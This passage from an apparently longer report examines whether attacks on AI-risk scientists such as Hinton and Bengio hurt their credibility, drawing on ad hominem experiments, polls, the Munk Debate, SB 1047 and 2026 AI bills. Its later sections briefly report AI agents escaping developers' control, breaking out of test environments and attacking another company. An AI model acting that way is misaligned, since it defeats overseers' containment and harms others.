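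These donors did fund LawZero from the start, though, and a new institute depends most on its first donors. As with Russell, Open Philanthropy was backing someone who already believed AI could cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was still backing LawZero in January 2026, when Fortune reported that Bengio was growing more optimistic. His optimism doesn't show that he is independent of his donors, because they are paying for a promising technical solution.

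## Experiments on attacks against scientists

Psychologists have tested how much weight people give to attacks on scientists. They have mostly done this by inventing a scientist, attacking him in a sentence or two and asking participants what they now think of him. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that attacks Hinton, Bengio or Russell, but the existing studies can still show which accusations tend to do damage and how much an attack harms the person who makes it.

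### Charges about motive and charges about competence

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues gave 439 students at five American colleges a list of scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. The claims were invented or obscure, so that no student would already have a firm opinion. In one, a Dr Martinez of the University of Oklahoma said that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers.

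Each student read 12 such claims, six on their own and six with a sentence attacking the evidence, the scientist or both. The researchers mixed in 12 other claims to disguise the purpose of the study. Students marked their attitude to the truth of each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The researchers compared each answer with the average for the same claim without an attack. They repeated the experiment with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83.

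The table shows how far support for a claim fell, in points, after each attack. The figure in brackets is the effect size, Cohen's d, which is the fall divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Target of the attack | What participants read | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The study had no control group | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
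| Evidence and scientist | He fabricated data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| Scientist: past misconduct | He fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| Scientist: conflict of interest | The powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| Scientist: reputation | Many researchers in his field think he is sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |
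| Scientist: education | His degree came from a university with very low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |

A paid consultancy did about as much damage as a missing control group or fraud, although the researchers had expected criticism of the evidence to do more damage than any purely personal attack. The differences among the first four rows could be due to chance. The two attacks on competence had little or no effect. The charge of sloppiness may have had a small one, since the students' figures are consistent with a true fall of between 0.02 and 0.28 points.

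Participants probably overreacted to the consultancy, since a paid consultant may still have done his study properly. A study without a control group is poor support for the claim however honest the researcher is. Barnes and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists, by contrast, thought a researcher's methods mattered much more to his credibility than his funding did. They also suggest that the effect on lay people may help the anti-vaccine movement, because 91% of anti-vaccine websites allege conflicts of interest in medicine.

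If these results carried over to AI, a critic would do more damage by mentioning LawZero's need for funds than by calling Hinton too old to keep up. But the study tested only a narrow range of charges. Dr Martinez was taking money from a company that would profit if people believed him, whereas Hinton's stake in Cohere gives him a reason to say the opposite of what he says. Nobody in the study accused a scientist of guilt, vanity or belonging to a cult. The attacks on competence were also vague. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was a specific mistake, stated in his own words, and citing it could damage his credibility more than a rumour of sloppiness would.

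The study also did not measure what people would have thought of the foot powder if they had never heard of Dr Martinez, so nobody can tell whether the attacks merely cancelled his testimony or convinced people that he was wrong.

### Abuse that resembles a question about expertise

An attack may work better if it looks fair. *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2011) describes a long series of experiments in the Netherlands on what people consider fair in an argument. Participants read short dialogues and rated the last reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable).

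Abusive replies scored 2.91 on average. In one, somebody who says that a Ford drives better is told that he doesn't know the first thing about cars. Replies that questioned a speaker's motives, such as telling a man who recommends a building contractor that his father-in-law owns the company, scored 3.89. "You too" replies scored 4.45. Replies that the researchers considered sound averaged 5.29, and some of these were personal attacks. In one, a scientist calls his own integrity impeccable, and his opponent points out that he has twice been caught tampering with his results. Participants in Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia put the kinds of reply in the same order.

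This order fits what Barnes and colleagues found, although the two teams measured different things. People thought it less reasonable to deny someone's competence than to question their motives, and denying a scientist's competence also did less to change people's minds.

Yet abusive attacks are common, and audiences often don't object to them. *The disguised 'abusive ad hominem' empirically investigated* (2012), by the same three researchers, suggests that this is because abuse can imitate a legitimate question about an expert's authority, like those on Walton's list. The researchers tested this in two experiments, again with dialogues and a seven-point scale.

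*Toward an experimental account of argumentation* (Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2014) reproduces some of the dialogues. In one, a museum curator says that a renovated building is safe and can reopen, and a journalist answers that the curator may know about art but not about building safety. The researchers classed this as disguised abuse, because the curator had not asked anyone to rely on his expertise. In another, a divorce lawyer predicts a criminal's sentence and says that as a lawyer she knows these things. Her friend asks why he should believe a divorce lawyer, which is a fair reply because she had appealed to her own authority.

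Participants found disguised abuse less unreasonable than plain abuse, and on average rated it neither reasonable nor unreasonable. The team later found that people also tolerate threats more when they sound like friendly advice, and *For your own good* (2026) reports the same result in China.

The experiments suggest that an audience will tolerate a complaint about someone's lack of expertise more readily than an insult, even when the complaint is irrelevant. *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks* (Garssen, 2008) gives an example from Dutch television. The journalist Jort Kelder said that it was immoral for the lawyer Bram Moszkowicz to defend two men who were enemies. Moszkowicz replied that Kelder was a "quizmaster" who knew nothing about such matters. Kelder had made a moral criticism and claimed no legal expertise, but neither the interviewer nor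 later commentators objected to the reply. Moszkowicz's reply has the same form as Cantrill's complaint that Hinton's claims go beyond his expertise.

Under Garssen's test, it is fair to question a speaker's expertise when he has relied on his own authority, as the signatories of the extinction statement did. The test is too strict in the case of the curator and the journalist. The curator gave little evidence that the building was safe, so the journalist had little more than his word for it and good reason to ask what he knew about buildings. Participants who gave the journalist's reply a middling score may have been more accurate than the theory.

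People who disapprove of a personal attack may still be persuaded by it. In *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, Oaksford and Hahn (2013) measured how convincing people found personal attacks, rather than how reasonable. They varied the source's reliability and participants' prior beliefs. Beliefs changed roughly as Bayes' theorem predicts from the source's reliability, and whether a remark broke the Dutch team's rules of discussion made no detectable difference. Oaksford and Hahn say this second result needs further experiments.

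### What an attack costs the attacker

Personal attacks also damage the people who make them. In *Insinuated vs Asserted Ad Hominem*, De Oliveira Fernandes and Oswald (2024) had 50 English speakers read 39 short dialogues. In each dialogue, one person makes a claim, such as that a certain brand of car is the most reliable, and a second person disagrees by giving an ordinary reason, openly attacking the first person, or hinting at an attack. Participants then rated the second person from 0 to 10 on three components of trust.

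| Second person's reply | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reason | 6.17 | 5.52 | 6.05 |
| Insinuated attack | 3.73 | 3.06 | 3.78 |
| Open attack | 3.35 | 2.47 | 3.20 |

Attackers lost two to three points on every measure, and those who insinuated lost only about half a point less than those who attacked openly. In an earlier experiment in the same series, insinuation won no more agreement than an open attack, so its main advantage is that it makes the attacker look slightly better.

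This suggests that Huang would have done better with his audience by arguing against Hinton's reasoning than by saying "Enough predictions." However, the attackers in these dialogues were speaking to their target's face. Critics usually talk about Hinton when he is absent, often to listeners who already agree with them, and De Oliveira Fernandes and Oswald suspect that attacks on absent people may hurt the attacker less.

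### Scientists who campaign

Critics accuse Hinton and Bengio of campaigning as well as reporting what they know. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether campaigning makes a scientist less credible. One of them describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*. In the summer of 2014, they showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The posts represented six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

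ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reports that five of the six posts did no detectable harm to the credibility of Wilson or his colleagues. The exception was a post recommending more nuclear power stations. Wilson lost no credibility when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations, so the harm seems to have come from the unpopularity of nuclear power rather than from recommending a policy.

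On this evidence, Bengio could ask governments to license advanced AI without losing much trust, at least among people who don't dislike the idea. He might lose more trust by calling for a halt to AI development. In a commentary on the study, the climate scientist Simon Donner warned against taking it as "a green light" for scientists to say anything they like, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

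Taking sides in party politics is riskier. In online experiments with 3,700 Americans, people trusted politically neutral academics most. Credibility fell as an academic's posts became more partisan in either direction, and it fell furthest among people with opposing views. When Hinton insulted Trump, he both took a side and made a personal attack, so he probably lost some trust among Republicans whose support he needs for regulation.

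### Scientists who hedge or change their minds

Hinton admits that his 10% is a "wild guess", which may make him sound either honest or ignorant. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a study of what happens to texts as AI models pass them on, contains some indirect evidence. Participants read two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one assertive. They rated the appropriateness of each text's level of confidence almost equally, at 3.72 and 3.65, so the cautious text did no worse on that measure.

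Other participants read versions that AI models had repeatedly rewritten. The rewriting made the cautious text more assertive, its score rose to 4.74, and readers found it more credible. But the models also polished the prose, and the assertive text gained credibility too, so the improvement may have had little to do with sounding certain.

The psychologists Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found that confident advisers lost credibility when people learned that the advisers had been wrong. When an adviser's record was unavailable or costly to check, people followed confident advisers whether or not they were accurate. Anyone can check Hinton's confident forecast about radiologists against what happened, but his vague estimate of the risk of extinction gives critics little to refute.

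Hinton also changed his mind about the danger, which critics can present as inconsistency. The communication researcher Benjamin Lyons and colleagues tested the effect of such a change with recordings of Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops and later supported them. Americans who heard him describe his conversion became more favourable to the crops than those who heard him simply recommend them. They did not trust him more, but they found his argument stronger, which seems to explain the effect. Hinton's story may help him in the same way, because it gives listeners the reason he changed his mind.

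People give extra weight to a speaker who argues against his own interest. In a 1960s experiment, Elaine Walster and colleagues gave students an interview with a convicted criminal. He persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that courts should have less power, but he was very persuasive when he argued that they should have more. Hinton's investment in Cohere should help his credibility if listeners know about it and understand that it gives him a reason to play down the dangers of AI. A critic who says only that he "has investments in AI" could make the same investment look like a conflict of interest.

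### Experiments with warnings about AI

Several studies have presented participants with warnings about AI from well-known speakers, but they changed the message along with the speaker. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned texts: an excerpt from Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a scenario by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. If readers of Russell had reacted most strongly, either his name or his argument could have been the reason. The same problem affects *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, whose materials included a video of Elon Musk and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments varied only the content of the headlines.

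*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at Harvard before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. Newcomers may have relied more on the speakers, in which case attacks on the speakers would affect them most, or they may have been hearing the arguments for the first time.

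*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) comes closest to testing the motive charge, though it concerns chatbots rather than scientists. Participants talked to a chatbot designed to change their opinions. Some first read a general warning, and in one study others also learned their chatbot's goal. The warnings helped people resist persuasion. Barnes and colleagues showed people the attacks on scientists only after the scientists' claims, but many people will hear that Hinton is a "doomer" before they hear his reasons. The chatbot study suggests that an early attack could work too, though people may be more suspicious of a machine than of a professor.

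In 2025 the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that the public views AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, though opinion of AI scientists is less divided by party. An attack might damage their credibility less because they have less trust to lose, or more because people believe it more readily.

### A trial that would settle the question

Dr Martinez had no reputation and could not reply, whereas Hinton has a Nobel Prize, plenty of opportunities to answer, and admirers who might ignore a charge that would ruin a stranger's credibility. Participants in most of these studies also read each attack once and gave their opinions immediately, whereas the public may hear the same charge for years. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), an experiment on messages about AI, suggests future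 research on the source of a message and on repeated exposure.

A better trial would use a real recording of Hinton explaining how AI could take control, and accusations that critics have actually made. Researchers would randomly assign people to six groups.

| Group | Hears Hinton's warning | Then reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | An unrelated article |
| 2 | Yes | An unrelated article |
| 3 | Yes | A competence charge: he was wrong about radiologists |
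| 4 | Yes | A motive charge: he warns out of guilt |
| 5 | Yes | A membership charge: fear of AI is a cult |
| 6 | Yes | LeCun's argument that intelligent machines need not want to dominate |

Half the people in groups 3, 4 and 5 would also hear Hinton's reply. Everyone would then estimate the probability of catastrophe, say whether they support licensing advanced AI, and rate their trust in Hinton and Bengio. They would answer the same questions a month later, because people may forget an attack sooner than the warning, or vice versa.

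Group 1 would provide the measurement that Barnes and colleagues lacked. If people who read the guilt charge ended up with the same beliefs as group 1, the charge would have cancelled the effect of Hinton's testimony. If they ended up less worried than group 1, they would have wrongly treated a discredited warning as evidence of safety. The ratings of Bengio would show whether the cult charge also affects how people rate a scientist whom nobody had mentioned.

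Researchers could also ask participants how likely Hinton would be to warn if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. The two answers give each participant's likelihood ratio, which determines how much it would be reasonable for that participant's belief to change. A larger change would suggest that the attack had worked by something other than the information in it.

The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

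n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. An effect of 0.5, close to those that Barnes and colleagues found for motive charges, needs only 63 people per group. A single article about a famous man will probably have a much smaller effect, and detecting one of 0.1 takes about 1,570 per group. With three of the six groups divided in two, that makes nine groups and about 14,000 people, plus replacements for those who drop out. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800, so this is feasible. By the same formula, Kotcher's groups of roughly 200 could reliably detect only losses of credibility of about 0.28 or more, so Dr Wilson's posts may have done some harm that the study missed.

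To test the effect of repetition, researchers could send some participants a new version of the same charge every week for two months. Afterwards, they would have to explain the experiment to all participants and give them the scientist's reply and the evidence against any false charge.

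## What surveys, a debate vote and political decisions show

Nobody has run such a trial, so the evidence about the attacks' effects outside the laboratory is indirect. If the attacks had badly damaged the scientists' credibility, we would expect fewer people to share their fears, audiences to turn against them in debates, and officials to stop inviting them or to repeat the critics' charges when rejecting their advice. Polls, one public debate and several political decisions allow a rough check, although other causes could produce the same results or hide them.

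### How many people fear extinction

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were concerned. When YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults that November, 43% were. The fall was small but probably real, since chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 2.3 points between simple random samples of these sizes. The news that Hinton had left Google, his first interviews, the extinction statement and Marc Andreessen's essay calling fear of AI a cult all came between the two polls. The total changed little, though the warnings and the attacks may have cancelled each other out.

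The total does not show a later split between liberals and conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This split seems to be recent. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

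The attacks could have contributed to the split. David Sacks worked for Donald Trump, and Jensen Huang's optimism matches the president's, as Scribner notes, so conservatives may have found these critics more believable than liberals did. But conservatives could also have followed Trump, who promoted AI, without hearing anything about Hinton. Hinton's insult to Trump can't explain the gap, because he made it in October, after YouGov had published its figures. Conservatives did not become less worried, so if the attacks affected them, it was by keeping their worry from rising.

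Other polls from 2026 gave very different totals, largely because they asked different questions. Jain's *NEW POLL* (2026) reports that the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) each reported another set of results in September.

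| Poll | Opinion | Share who held it |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, November 2023 | The same | 43% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Common Dreams, September 2026 | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73%, including 38% very concerned |

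Quinnipiac's wording is easy to agree with, because someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a hundred can truthfully say she is concerned about it. Agreeing with The Argument's wording requires a much stronger belief. If "likely" means more than 50%, over a quarter of American voters think the risk is higher than Hinton's public estimate of 10% to 20%.

Headlines add to the confusion. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covers a Politico poll that is apparently the source of the 63%. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which seems to describe the same poll, reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were terrified.

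Jain's most surprising finding is how little the fear of extinction affects voters' priorities. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. About 2% thought extinction likely and also named AI, which is roughly 7% of everyone who thought it likely. People who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more inclined than other voters to treat it as a priority. Some may have felt that nothing could be done, and others may have given the pollster an answer they had never thought about. Either way, a politician could safely ignore these voters in the summer of 2026, however much they trusted Hinton.

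The polls agree more on what to do. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, and that most were worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys to see whether such results depend on wording. The wording did change the totals, and 37% took a middle answer when the Pew Research Center offered one. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, including by 52% to 9% in Pew's.

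We can't tell from these results where people got their opinions. Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and by September there were public reports of agents that had escaped and attacked another company. Yet the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had hardly changed since Quinnipiac's March poll. More people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%), which is closer to Bengio's emphasis than to Hinton's best-known argument, about subgoals.

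### Whom people trust

No pollster appears to have published a rating of Hinton, Bengio or Russell by name. Nobody knows how many people have heard of them, or how many have heard that one of them was wrong about radiologists. The available figures are for whole groups.

Most Americans trust scientists to act in the public's best interests, although fewer do than before the COVID-19 pandemic (Kikuchi 2026, *Americans’ confidence in scientists*). In November 2026, only 33% of American adults had confidence in technology executives, the lowest figure for any group in a Pew survey (Ludwig 2026, *Key finding*). When Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of AI companies, 3% of respondents trusted them a lot, 21% trusted them somewhat, and 45% did not trust them at all.

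Huang is therefore a poor messenger for an attack on a scientist, at least with the general public. The same figures may explain why critics like to call warnings of extinction advertising. If listeners come to see Hinton as part of the AI industry, he moves from a group that most people trust to one that most people don't. The chief executives who signed the extinction statement alongside him may have made it easier to see him that way.

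A British survey supports this reading. The Policy Institute at King's College London and the charity Sense about Science had YouGov ask 4,262 adults to rate their trust in scientists out of ten. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) reports that 63% gave seven or more and only 5% gave three or less. But high trust was less common for climate scientists (54%), scientists in government (42%) and those in private companies (34%). On these figures, calling Hinton a Google man should damage his credibility more than calling him a bad forecaster.

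The survey's main conclusion was that trust in scientists depends less on judgements of their expertise than on whether people feel scientists are "on the side of people like them." This fits the experiments by Barnes and colleagues, in which doubts about a scientist's competence hardly mattered and his consultancy fees mattered a lot. The survey's conclusion also suggests that Hinton's remarks about Trump could reduce trust in him more than his mistakes. Among Britons with low trust in scientists, 40% thought that scientists care more about social and political causes than about scientific progress, compared with one in ten of those with high trust. The figures can't show whether people distrust scientists because they seem political or call them political because they already distrust them.

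The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should decide how advanced AI develops. The three most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by the companies developing AI. Nearly three-quarters of respondents wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The institute had an interest in the result because it campaigns for such a pause. Quinnipiac, which does not, found that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed this. Public support for putting scientists in charge is hard to reconcile with the idea that critics have turned the public against scientists who ask for regulation, although people can hold that view without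 believing what three particular scientists say.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is not the Margaret Mitchell who led Google's AI ethics team. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* records that the event sold out Roy Thomson Hall.

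Bengio told the audience how ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind, and talked mostly about people who would use AI to do harm. Tegmark described how weapons had progressed from sticks to guns to bombs, each able to kill more people than the last. He asked for humility, because nobody could rule out losing control of a machine cleverer than its makers.

LeCun agreed that such machines were coming, but argued that engineers would not be foolish enough to build ones they couldn't control, and that people with good intentions would have better AI than criminals. Melanie Mitchell doubted that the machines were coming soon. She said that researchers in the 1960s had also believed they were close, and that talk of extinction took attention away from real problems. She called the other side's fears ungrounded speculation. This was the closest anyone came to accusing an opponent of incompetence,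 but it was a complaint about evidence, and Bengio and Tegmark were there to answer it.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said that they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that LeCun and Melanie Mitchell won by a three-point swing, which implies a final vote of 64% to 36%. But Global Nerdy, a technology blog, reported a gain of four points, and an early count of 61% to 39% implied a gain of six.

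The Canadian news site The Hub reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, in an article that Munk Debates (2023) lists. But three points was the net change, and hundreds of people could have switched in each direction. If 9% of each side had changed their minds, the majority would have lost 6 points and gained only 3, because it started with about two-thirds of the audience. Its share would have fallen from 67% to 64% even though the two teams were equally persuasive.

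Another problem is that the people who replied to the email vote may not have been typical. Suppose nobody changed their mind, but 40% of the resolution's opponents replied and only 35% of its supporters did. The result would again be 64% to 36%. In a hall with about 2,600 seats, three points amount to roughly 80 people.

Unlike the debate audience, the audience at the Harvard event on AI extinction in March 2026 became more worried. Its median estimate of the risk afterwards was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. But neither audience resembled the public, and the two events had different speakers and formats and took place when AI was at different stages.

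The Toronto vote would not have shown that attacking scientists works, even if the swing had been large and certain, because LeCun spent his time on the argument rather than on attacking Bengio. The two men had also shared a Turing Award, so the audience couldn't defer to the more eminent one. At most, the vote suggests that a respected colleague can argue effectively against a warning without discrediting the person who gives it.

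### California's SB 1047

California came close to passing a law that all three scientists supported. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required their developers to write and follow a plan to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths or an attack causing at least $500 million of damage. It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

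In August, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote a letter calling the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Opponents were already questioning the motives and judgment of the people behind it. LeCun wrote that rules of this kind rested on an illusion of existential risk pushed by "a handful of delusional think-tanks", which comes close to attacking people for the group they belong to. Others accused Dan Hendrycks of hoping to profit from the bill. The political arm of his Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored it, and he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, while the bill would have made audits compulsory. The conflict of interest was real and fair to raise, and he gave up his shares in July.

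The politicians who opposed the bill mostly did not attack the scientists' credibility. Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren complained that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited the objections of Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist as eminent in image recognition as Hinton is in neural networks. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

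His veto message gives several reasons, which the table compares with the charges against the scientists.

| Newsom's reason | Nearest charge | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| The bill covers only the largest models, and smaller ones may prove as dangerous, so it could give the public a "false sense of security" | None | It assumes that the danger is real |
| It ignores whether a system makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data | Extinction distracts from present harms | Similar, but the complaint is about the bill |
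| No "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems supports it | The warnings are unscientific | The closest match, though it names nobody |
| It could hold back useful innovation | None | An economic argument |

Newsom also wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not mention anyone's age, guilt, forecasts or friends. This omission is only weak evidence that the charges did not influence him, because a governor who privately thought Hinton was a crank would have had no reason to say so in a public document.

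Pressure from industry and fellow Democrats is a simpler explanation for Newsom's veto than claims that Hinton was too old. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm all opposed the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California had asked Newsom to veto it. Earlier that month, he had told a technology conference in San Francisco that the bill might have a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. He began his veto message by boasting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

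The scientists did lose some access. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and two other scholars would help the state design better rules. None of the letter's four signatories was among them. Li had published an article against the bill in August, and her start-up, World Labs, had just raised $230 million from investors who included Andreessen's firm. Her financial interest deserves the same scrutiny as Hendrycks's, but neither's interest proves them wrong. Her appointment shows that an official can set aside one group of experts without anyone smearing them, as long as another expert of similar standing disagrees with them.

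The defeat was also only partial. Li's group reported in June 2025 and recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. On 29 September, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but leaves out the vetoed bill's compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. If attacks on the scientists had made the subject politically damaging in California, Newsom would probably not have returned to it so soon.

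### The White House

Officials in Washington have come much closer to repeating the charges. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Bengio had led an international scientific report on AI safety for the summit. Vance did not mention him, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

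In August 2025 Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no company had raced ahead of the others with a system that improved itself. This charge of incompetence rests on a checkable forecast that some people had made. It is weaker against Hinton, Bengio and Russell, whose warnings didn't depend on a single company pulling ahead. In October he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Both men attacked companies or "doomers" in general, which let them dismiss the warnings without explaining what was wrong with a particular scientist.

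The policy seems to have come before these attacks. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. His administration has since wanted faster AI development to compete with China and strengthen the economy. Someone with those aims would reject licensing whether or not Hinton had a good forecasting record. The attacks may have helped officials defend the policy, but there is little sign that they produced it.

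Congress has not always followed the White House either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although Sacks had supported the ban. Scientists' critics could not prevent that result, but the senators who opposed the ban talked mainly about children's safety, musicians' rights and the powers of the states, so the scientists can't claim much credit for it.

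### A closed briefing and a public letter

Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on what he called AI's "extraordinary dangers". According to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, the speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. The briefing took place on 16 September and was closed, so nobody outside can say whether a senator asked Hinton about radiologists.

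After more than three years of attacks, Hinton could still get an audience at the Capitol. This is a weaker sign of influence than it seems, because Sanders was already alarmed about AI and chose the speakers. By Hinton's own account, the senators who came were already worried. Sceptical senators may have stayed away because the attacks had damaged his credibility, but they may also have been uninterested or busy.

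Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) reported five days before the briefing that dozens of lawmakers in both parties were already promoting proposals to regulate AI models, so the briefing can't have started the activity in Congress. Cotra's presence suggests one reason for their interest. By 2026 the scientists could bring someone who had examined a case of a system escaping its developers' control, whereas in 2023 they had to ask senators to imagine one.

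As he left, Hinton warned that there was "perhaps one year" left to set limits, according to Fourlis's HuffPost Greece report *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). The warning put his own credibility at risk. If September 2027 arrives without strong rules or a disaster, critics will probably add this deadline to the one for radiologists. That would be partly unfair, since he meant the time left to act, not the date of a catastrophe. But a deadline of that kind is hard to check even afterwards, which is another good reason not to set one.

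Huang attacked Hinton a week after the briefing. On 13 October Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter on AI models that can hack. Constantin reports that they asked for an international body to set standards for containing such models and record containment failures.

This request depends far less on the scientists' personal authority than the extinction statement did. A reader who thinks Hinton's 10% estimate is worthless can still accept that agents have broken out of test environments and that someone should count these incidents. A long list of signatures also gives some protection against attacks on individuals, though less against the charge that the signatories all belong to one movement.

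The *Guardian* published Hinton's insult to Trump on the same day. The timing was unfortunate because an international body on AI would have little power without the United States. This time, the scientists' critics had nothing to do with it. Seven weeks later, it is too early to judge the letter, because governments usually take years to set up an international body, even when they trust the people who propose it.

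### The bills before Congress in December

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

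| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Nearest idea from the scientists |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Independent evaluation, but without Russell's fixed limit on risk |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Bengio's licences; Hinton's comparison with the approval of medicines |
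| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm third parties, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow | Independent checks during development as well as before release |

The resemblance doesn't prove that the scientists persuaded anyone. Governments already require approval before medicines and aircraft are sold, so a legislator could think of doing the same for AI without the scientists' help. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would also suit people who reject the warnings, since Huang and Bryan Cantrill both prefer liability to licensing. Still, if attacks on the scientists had discredited their proposals, those proposals would be unlikely to reappear in stronger form than in 2024. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing a model, which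 SB 1047 did not.

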